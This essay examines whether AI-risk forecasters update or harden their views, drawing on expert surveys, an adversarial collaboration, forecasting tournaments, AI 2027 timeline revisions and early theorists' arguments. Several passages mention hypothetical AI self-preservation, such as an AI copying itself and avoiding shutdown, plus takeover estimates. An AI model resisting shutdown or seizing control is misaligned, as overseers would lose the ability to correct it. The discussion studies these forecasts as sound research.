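The "controllable tool" view is that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The "uncontrollable agent" view is that sufficiently advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who agreed with one part of a view tended to agree with the rest of it. Those who held the tool view also wanted human-level AI sooner and knew less about AI safety research. For example, 41% of those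 who knew little about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

The two camps overlap more than their names suggest. Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, although the statements belong to different camps. A person can consistently think that a risk is exaggerated and still worth some concern. Many experts may hold moderate views that don't fit either description.

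Field also proposes that many skeptics are unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of robust worldviews. About 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for their skepticism, a clear account of the worry should have moved them, as Soares's talk moved newcomers. But the Harvard audience was sympathetic from the start and heard an hour of discussion, whereas these experts read for less than five minutes.

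The experiment was also too small to show that the passages had no effect. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per passage. With groups that small, a researcher can reliably detect only differences of more than about 0.8 standard deviations between two passages. The students who wrote essays on tuition fees shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and this experiment would probably have missed a shift of that size. Rating all nine statements just before reading may also have committed people slightly to their answers.

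Some of the experts explained why they weren't persuaded. One wrote that a reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and that the same logic would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Another found no evidence in the passage, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Similar complaints could come from people who have become resistant to evidence or from people who have read carefully. An essay that extends a trend line doesn't report a new finding, so an expert may be right to give it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

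### Eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute made a much more serious attempt to change minds by running an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on questions or tests that could settle their dispute. In a forecasting tournament the institute had already run, four months of discussion barely moved either side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some critics thought that the participants hadn't engaged enough or hadn't understood each other, and the new project partly tested that complaint. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

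Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants took part. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The skeptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31, so a lack of effort can't explain why the skeptics stayed skeptical. They read a series of essays on the case for worry and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarize the other's position before looking for cruxes together.

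The skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. Some of that convergence may not reflect learning, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people partly for their extreme estimates, and extreme answers tend to be a little less extreme when people are asked again.

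Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4, which was released just before the project. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, which cuts the odds by a factor of 3.5, and gave this as part of the reason. Only one of the six mentioned learning more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which is the kind of thing someone could learn from a debate. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who only corrected a typo.

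The researchers had picked the concerned participants because they could present their side clearly, and the skeptics because they had written good explanations of their forecasts. Both groups were therefore well rehearsed before they spent eight weeks defending their views. Several of the concerned participants still responded to reassuring news during those weeks, which is some evidence against hardening. They might have responded even more if they had spent the time on something else, but the project had no comparison group to test this.

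Discussion moved people less than news did, which isn't surprising, since participants heard arguments and read comments but didn't test any AI systems. The groups could describe each other's positions fairly well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to have caused their disagreement.

The concerned group's list of its best arguments began with the claim that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics left this claim out when they summarized the concerned group's case, as a reader pointed out in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's online account of the project.

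### Scoring a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. For 33 of the most promising, people spent about ten minutes per crux estimating how likely the event was to happen by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. They spent about an hour on each of four further questions, some of which were more detailed versions of earlier ones.

The researchers scored each crux by how much uncertainty a person could expect to lose by learning the answer. The figures they report match a standard measure of uncertainty, which for a probability p is

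H(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

A person's uncertainty is largest when she assigns a probability of 50% and zero when she assigns 0% or 100%. The value of a crux is how much she expects learning the answer to reduce her uncertainty, on average.

One of their examples fits Ruth, who starts with a 20% estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose she sees a 35% chance that, by 2030, an AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Using base-10 logarithms, her uncertainty is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 afterwards. The crux would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty, where 100% means learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. The best cruxes removed about as much for the typical concerned participant.

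A crux can be informative for both people and still leave them disagreeing as much as before, so Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each crux should reduce the disagreement between a skeptic and a concerned participant. The question about self-copying did best and was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. The pair below, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, got the middle score.

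| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe at the start | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A compromise between their two forecasts puts the chance of a positive finding at about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. The reduction is 5.35% on the researchers' own logarithmic scale, which is why they say the best crux closes about 5% of the gap.

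### Why the best crux did so little

In the table, Blake and Yael end up further apart in percentage points if testers find the dangerous abilities, because both become more worried and Yael has more room to move. They come closer only if testers find nothing, and then only because Yael becomes less worried. The crux therefore reduces disagreement mainly by reassuring concerned people when several years pass without such a finding.

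A skeptic's low estimate also limits how much she can expect to change her mind. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later be above 1%, because then her estimate should already be higher than 0.1%. The median skeptic said the finding would take her from about 0.1% to 1%, but she gave it only a 1% chance. So she expected to move very little, even though she said this evidence would move her a lot, and the 5% figure is not a measure of closed-mindedness.

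The median concerned participant, by contrast, would stay at 25% after the same finding. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time, and for some the two considerations roughly canceled out. Both responses are reasonable, even though a critic who expected every worried person to become more worried would find this suspicious.

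The participants also trusted different people. One crux was whether at least three of five well-known AI safety researchers, including Soares, would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. The median skeptic wouldn't change theirs, and one explained that these researchers think so differently that their change of mind might mean little. Learning the answer would be expected to widen the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

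Relying on people whose reasoning you trust is sensible, and Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind among such people as a sign of new evidence. But if each skeptic responds only when the others do, the whole group could be slow to respond to a finding that each member would have accepted alone. From outside, this would look like hardening even if nobody had rehearsed any arguments.

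All these scores depend on people's predictions of their own reactions, which are only a rough guide to how they will respond. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them when governments began to pay attention. One question asked about two separate disasters in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said she would raise her estimate to 37% if this happened. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without any disaster.

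Part of the disagreement may also be about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics gave 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen. A finding from before 2030 can be much stronger evidence about 2045 than about 2450, so a skeptic can reasonably wait longer before changing her mind.

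### Which outcome needs a long argument

The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics preferred historical patterns and demonstrations. The skeptics often said that many things have to go wrong in sequence before humanity dies out. If Omar thinks catastrophe requires five things to happen, and gives each a 26% chance once the earlier ones have happened, he arrives at his 0.12%.

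But the concerned participants could make the same kind of argument in reverse. If Ruth thinks that survival requires three things to go right, and gives each a 93% chance, the chance of survival is about 80%, which leaves her 20% chance of catastrophe. One concerned participant called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Both multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps, but they differ in which outcome they treat as the exception.

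How people set up a chain of steps strongly affects how far a single finding can move their estimates. If Omar learns for certain that one of his five steps will happen, his estimate rises only to about 0.46%, because the other four still have to happen. If Ruth learns for certain that one of her three safeguards will fail, she has to conclude that catastrophe is coming. Neither of them has hardened, but bad news moves Omar's estimate much less because of how he set up the problem. He should at least ask whether one step happening makes the others more likely. An AI that evades shutdown is presumably also more likely to gather resources, so if he keeps the other four steps at 26%, he will raise his estimate too little.

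Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's account disagreed about what the difference between the groups means. One thought the concerned group might be engaging in special pleading unless it also trusted long arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a skeptic can just point out that it never has. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, even when someone needs them to make their case. This reader also thought that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds because, if they are right, their work is some of the most important in history.

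That last point is plausible, but the people with more to lose were also the ones who lowered their forecasts. It would be more useful to know how the same participants judge long arguments about other subjects, such as a pandemic or a financial crisis, which Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to study. If the concerned group trusted long arguments only when they were about AI, years of repeating the AI arguments would be one possible explanation.

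### Scientists who worked with their opponents

Small shifts in belief may be normal in adversarial collaborations, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) draws on surveys or interviews with 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in the social sciences. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider."

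At least 15 of the 22 AI forecasters revised their estimates, but that doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds more often than the scientists. The forecasters had to give a number, so going from 21% to 18% counts as a revision. A scientist answering an open question about whether anyone changed their mind would probably not mention a change that small.

The scientists had also collected new data, using methods both sides had agreed on. That should make belief change easier than in the AI project, which produced no test results. Yet none of the 29 said the results had favored their opponent's view more than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. If many of these projects had a clear loser, about half of the scholars should have been on the losing side. Either clear losers are rare, losing scholars didn't answer the survey, or they didn't think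 they had lost.

Isch and colleagues consider all of these possibilities. Neutral scholars who helped run some of the projects support the first. One had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't called for it because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. The second is also likely, because the researchers contacted 87 people and heard from nobody who had abandoned a collaboration partway. Philip Tetlock co-wrote both this survey and the report on the AI project, and he and Clark have long promoted the method, so they had little reason to play down its successes.

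Only the third possibility would suggest hardening. These scholars had published and defended their theories for years, and they may have found it easy to read a mixed result as support for their own side. But without a comparison group of scholars who saw the same data and had no theory to defend, nobody can tell how much of that came from years of defending one. The neutral participants could have been that group if someone had asked all of them, before and after the results, how likely they thought each theory was.

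## Whether forecasters changed their views as AI advanced

Many people recorded what they expected from AI before its recent progress, which was faster than almost anyone had predicted. Their forecasts allow a rough test, outside the laboratory, of whether the people with the most practiced views were slow to revise them in response.

### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Neither group's views on AI risk changed much during the tournament.

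Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for confirming evidence more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them soon.

The difference between short-range and long-range forecasts also has a more charitable explanation. Someone who expects danger only from systems far more capable than those of 2022 has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. If two camps make the same predictions for the next few years, events in those years can't show which camp is right. Most AI news is then about equally likely under either view, and a worried forecaster can keep her estimate for 2100 without ignoring evidence.

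Participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the forecasts scored. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

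| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. In each row, the experts gave the actual result between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all the scores. Taken together, the results probably favor trusting the experts about AI progress by a ratio of 3 or 4. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65, the product of all four, and the evidence would be overwhelming.

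Being right about benchmarks didn't make anyone's extinction forecasts more reliable, either. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because the experts had been even more overoptimistic about cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Omar could therefore admit that he had badly underestimated language models and still have little reason to defer to worried forecasters about 2100. He might have reason to worry more himself, though, since fast progress leaves less time to make AI safe.

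### Asking the same people again

The scoring shows who was wrong in 2022, but not who later changed their mind. Apparently nobody has asked the same participants the tournament's extinction questions again. The 2023 adversarial collaboration asked its own participants about catastrophe twice, but only eight weeks apart.

A different panel provides better data on a related question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on 264 experts and superforecasters who forecast how important AI would be by 2040, then answered again nine months later. Their scale put credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

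The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17, without an organized debate. The superforecasters started lower, which fits the record of the 2022 tournament, although the panel's superforecasters aren't necessarily the same people. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median of 2030.

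Most people changed their answers only a little. About 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than that. Some of this change must be noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answer to a hard question twice. A level is also a large step, so someone could have learned a lot from nine months of news and still be among the 74%.

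### The AI Futures Project

Davies found that people held on more firmly to explanations they had written than to ones they had read. This suggests that people who write long, detailed scenarios are most at risk of hardening their views. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote such a scenario in *AI 2027*, in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent within about three years. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

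The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has repeatedly revised its forecasts, which use several milestones. One is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

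| Date | Change | Forecast | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, with medians somewhat later | Trends, war games and expert feedback |
| December 2025 | Later | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Earlier | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can do |
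| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Superhuman AI researcher: even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | New data on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on revenue |
| November 2026 | Earlier | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (all the authors) | An outside study of progress at Anthropic |

The late 2025 revision is the most interesting one for hardening because it went against the scenario that had made the group famous. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario" (quoted in eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

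Some newspapers made this change look larger than it was, as the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The year 2027 had been the most likely year, not the median, and the two can be far apart when a forecast has a long tail. Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, but didn't reach 90% until 2195. The project's website also showed Eli Lifland's later dates by default, so anyone who compared those with the scenario was comparing two different people's forecasts.

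The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. The evaluation group METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a human expert, and tracks the longest tasks that AI systems can usually complete. Both had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. After seeing new models and an improved version of METR's test, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to four months and Lifland changed his to four and a half.

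Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to manage, from three years of a person's work to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Anyone can check a faster doubling time against METR's data, but this change depends on judgment. It may have been right, though it is the kind of adjustment a person could make to reach a conclusion they already favor.

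Calendar dates also make the two men's responses look more alike than they were. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by slightly less than a year and a half, and Lifland's by slightly more. But Kokotajlo's previous median was only about three and a half years away, so he cut his remaining time by almost two fifths, while Lifland cut his by about a quarter.

### One report and a jump to 2027

In November 2026 METR reported on an 11-week study of Anthropic. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark score. It guessed that AI itself was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI's contribution alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

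Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this speed-up very unexpected. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 now range from 35% to 65%.

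The forecasters may have changed their views too much. Suppose METR would publish a figure like this 80% of the time if AI really were speeding up progress that much, and 10% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises a 4% chance of such a speed-up to 25%. On those numbers, a single report, even a good one, should leave the forecaster thinking that the speed-up is probably smaller. Some of the group's calculations instead assume that the 1.7 is correct. In their defense, the 4% came from a model they knew to be rough, and other evidence also favored the larger speed-up, including Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI had automated.

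Outsiders also have less evidence than METR did. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration but cut the specific evidence for this from the public version. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

Kokotajlo said that the new forecast left him feeling fear, sadness and anger, so he evidently didn't welcome the news. But it also returned him to the year in the title of his best-known work, AI 2027. Someone who had hardened around a prediction would readily accept evidence for it, so his shift in November is weaker evidence of an open mind than his smaller shift in the other direction a year earlier. Nobody knows how much further he would have moved in 2025 if he hadn't written the scenario.

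His earlier record doesn't suggest that he habitually predicts too much too soon. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as almost entirely right. The exceptions it lists include two events that happened sooner than he expected: American restrictions on chip exports to China, and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy.

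### Late updates and possible overreactions

Other forecasters revised their forecasts in the same month. Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes many such revisions as people "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

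Mowshowitz's complaint suggests checking whether forecasters keep revising their views in the same direction, which requires no control group. A Bayesian can't predict the direction of her next revision, so a forecaster who keeps revising the same way has probably been giving each piece of evidence too little weight.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later METR's estimate was already about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in an essay titled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she reacted more to the overall picture than to the exact number.

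But forecasters can underestimate progress repeatedly without their views having hardened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Benjamin Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last or fade, so he often forecast something halfway between. That is reasonable when both are possible, even though the forecast will be wrong either way. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. He had corrected his assumptions by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

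Forecasters also revised their views in both directions. Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines spread quickly through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and how forecasts later that year became longer than they had been before those models. These swings suggest a community that reacts too much to the latest news, which is nearly the opposite of hardening, although some individuals may never have changed their views.

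The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has one of the longest public records among AI skeptics. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that human-level AI would not exist by 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Naming such tests years ahead makes the results harder to explain away. But Marcus was wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

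Many AI researchers shared Marcus's doubts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem, such as one of the famously hard Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026. A wrong forecast shared by most of a field is weak evidence that one person is stubborn. A better test would be how far Marcus raised his expectations after each surprise, compared with people who had been equally doubtful but hadn't said so in public.

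Some current skeptics give specific reasons for changing their views less. Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew uncomfortable with how much others were concluding from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR's report bears on how soon AI will automate AI research, but many people with longer timelines instead doubt that automated research would quickly produce AI that is better than experts at everything, because they think data from other fields will be slow to collect. METR didn't study that step, so its report shouldn't change their doubts about it.

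*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete in real research work. At 80% success, extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 for both. Naam published this evidence 11 days after the AI Futures Project's revision, and it counts against a forecast the group had just restated. The group's next update will therefore be a fairly good opportunity to see how it responds to contrary evidence.

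### What early theorists predicted about language models

The best-known accusation of hardening in this field is against the people who first argued that advanced AI would be dangerous. Critics say that these theorists expected machines to misunderstand what people want, that language models turned out to understand it quite well, and that the theorists are still just as worried.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is central to the dispute. He imagined a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away from it, and the device blows up the building and throws her body clear. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Readers can easily take this as a prediction that nobody will be able to tell a machine what they mean.

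However, other early texts say plainly that an advanced AI would understand what we mean. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that pursues its goal of making people happy by putting electrodes in their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," he wrote, but it would have no reason to care. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the same point a year earlier in the essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care".

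Matthew Barnett made a more careful version of the charge in 2023. He accepted that the theorists had expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he argued that they had also thought it would be very hard to produce a description of those values that people could inspect and give to an AI as its goal. GPT-4 seemed to come close, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was acceptable and get an answer about as sensible as most people's. Barnett thought the theorists should admit that this part of the problem had turned out easier than they expected.

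Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread him. He said he had been writing about giving an AI human values as its goals, which is different from a model being able to predict what people would approve of. Others added that a description of human values good enough for everyday questions might fail once a much more capable system searched for outcomes that scored well on it.

The older texts support Yudkowsky on the main point, since they already distinguished between knowing what people want and caring about it. But the story of the burning building depends on how hard it is to state a wish completely, and a system that can fill in the unstated parts reduces that difficulty. Barnett seems right that this was at least mildly good news.

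If Yudkowsky is right that any capable AI would understand human values, whether or not it was safe, then seeing an AI understand them has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change forecasters' estimates. Barnett could answer that the timing matters, because the understanding arrived in a system too weak to be dangerous, while people could still make use of it. If that was twice as likely in a world where AI is fairly easy to make safe as in one where it isn't, someone who began 95% sure of catastrophe should fall to about 90%. They might say "almost certainly" both before and after, so an onlooker couldn't tell whether they had accepted Barnett's argument in full or dismissed it.

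Yudkowsky revised his view of what language models could do. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 was "a bit smarter than I thought this technology was going to scale to", and that he was worried about the next one. His forecast about AI and mathematics had also been comparatively good. By early 2022 he had given at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This was twice the figure given by Paul Christiano, another early theorist, and well above that of either group in the tournament.

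A critic might still object that Yudkowsky became more worried whenever AI surprised him by being capable, but wasn't reassured when it showed a good grasp of human values. This pattern could be rational, but only if, as with Ruth and the safety test, some possible findings would count as good news. The dispute would be easier to settle if he had said in 2015 which abilities in an early AI system would reassure him, and by how much.

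### Changing a date and changing a risk estimate

Nearly all the revisions described here concern when AI will reach some level of ability, but they are easily mistaken for changes of view about how things will turn out. When the AI Futures Project pushed its dates back in late 2025, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". A delay makes destruction less likely only if people use the extra time well.

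A forecaster's estimate of AI risk can depend on how fast she expects AI to progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Suppose someone accepts those figures and, for simplicity, ignores anything in between. If AI news raises her estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, her risk estimate should rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. A large change in her timeline would therefore add about three percentage points to her risk estimate. Someone who is sure that AI will remain a harmless tool, however capable it becomes, could shorten her timeline by decades without changing her risk estimate.

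Hardening would matter most in risk estimates, but the public record on them is thin. The panel has asked about catastrophe in only one wave so far. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023, and Mowshowitz reports that Christiano warned in November 2026 of a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months. That is a large change in timing, but Christiano would have to estimate the same probability again to show whether he also thinks a takeover is more likely.

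Forecasters who announce that they were wrong attract attention, and those who don't change their views rarely write about it. Someone who follows AI news will therefore hear about far more people like Cotra and Kokotajlo than forecasters who looked at the same evidence and kept their views. The panel has less of this bias because it surveys people whether or not they changed their minds, but it misses those who dropped out between the two surveys.

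Above all, nobody assigned these forecasters to spend years arguing about AI, and there is no comparable group that spent those years on something else. The closest substitute is the panel's sample of the general public, who have presumably rehearsed these arguments least. Their average rating of AI's importance rose by only 0.07 over the nine months, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters. If rehearsal were the main cause of slow updating, the public should have moved most, but they probably also saw much less of the evidence.

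## How to explore a hypothetical and stay open to evidence

People who work on AI have to think about outcomes before most of the evidence arrives, so they can't entirely avoid rehearsal. Psychologists have tested several ways of limiting its effects. Most of their studies measured position shift, specifically whether people's beliefs became less one-sided, and only a few measured how people used later evidence. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on views about AI catastrophe or succession.

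### Explaining a second outcome

If explaining one outcome makes it seem more likely, explaining a different one might undo the effect. Hirt and Markman tested this in three experiments. In one, 307 students read a version of the firefighter cases in which half of each man's answers were risky and half were cautious, so there was no pattern. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, why they might make worse ones, or why attitude to risk might make no difference. Others explained two of these in turn, and a control group did math problems. Everyone then rated the true relationship between risk-taking and firefighting ability from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive).

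Students who explained only a positive relationship averaged 10.1, those who explained only a negative one averaged 5.9, and the control group averaged 8.2. The six groups that explained two relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, and none differed reliably from the control group. It made no difference which two they explained, so they weren't just averaging their own explanations. Explaining only one relationship also narrowed what students considered, and explaining a second reversed this. When they gave reasons for their ratings, students who had explained one relationship mentioned 1.3 possible relationships on average, while those who had explained two mentioned about 1.6, as did the control group.

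Another of the experiments was closer to forecasting. During the 1993 season, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first.

| What fans explained beforehand | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win by the Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Cubs | 51% |
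| The Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to win. Explaining how they might win barely lowered fans' estimate for the Expos, leaving it about as high as among fans who had explained only the Expos. Each group had only about 19 people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the Marlins and the more plausible teams was statistically reliable.

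Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs didn't rank those teams any higher. They moved up the Phillies, even though nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies were leading the division and went on to win it. A believable second explanation seems to have reminded people that the question was open, and they thought of other possibilities on their own.

So after Ruth writes an account of how AI could end humanity, she should explain another future that she finds believable. If she picks a utopia she finds absurd, she will probably learn only that her catastrophe looks plausible by comparison. Omar could help her find a more believable alternative. Taking his side for a while might also help her judge arguments better, as taking the other side did for Greenwald's students.

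It's less clear that she could balance one extinction scenario with another. In the remaining experiment, 548 students read about two high school football teams. Explaining a close win and then a convincing win by the same team removed the bias toward that team, even though the facts students remembered still favored it. But a close win and a convincing win are different results. Nobody tested explaining two routes to the same result, as two extinction scenarios would be.

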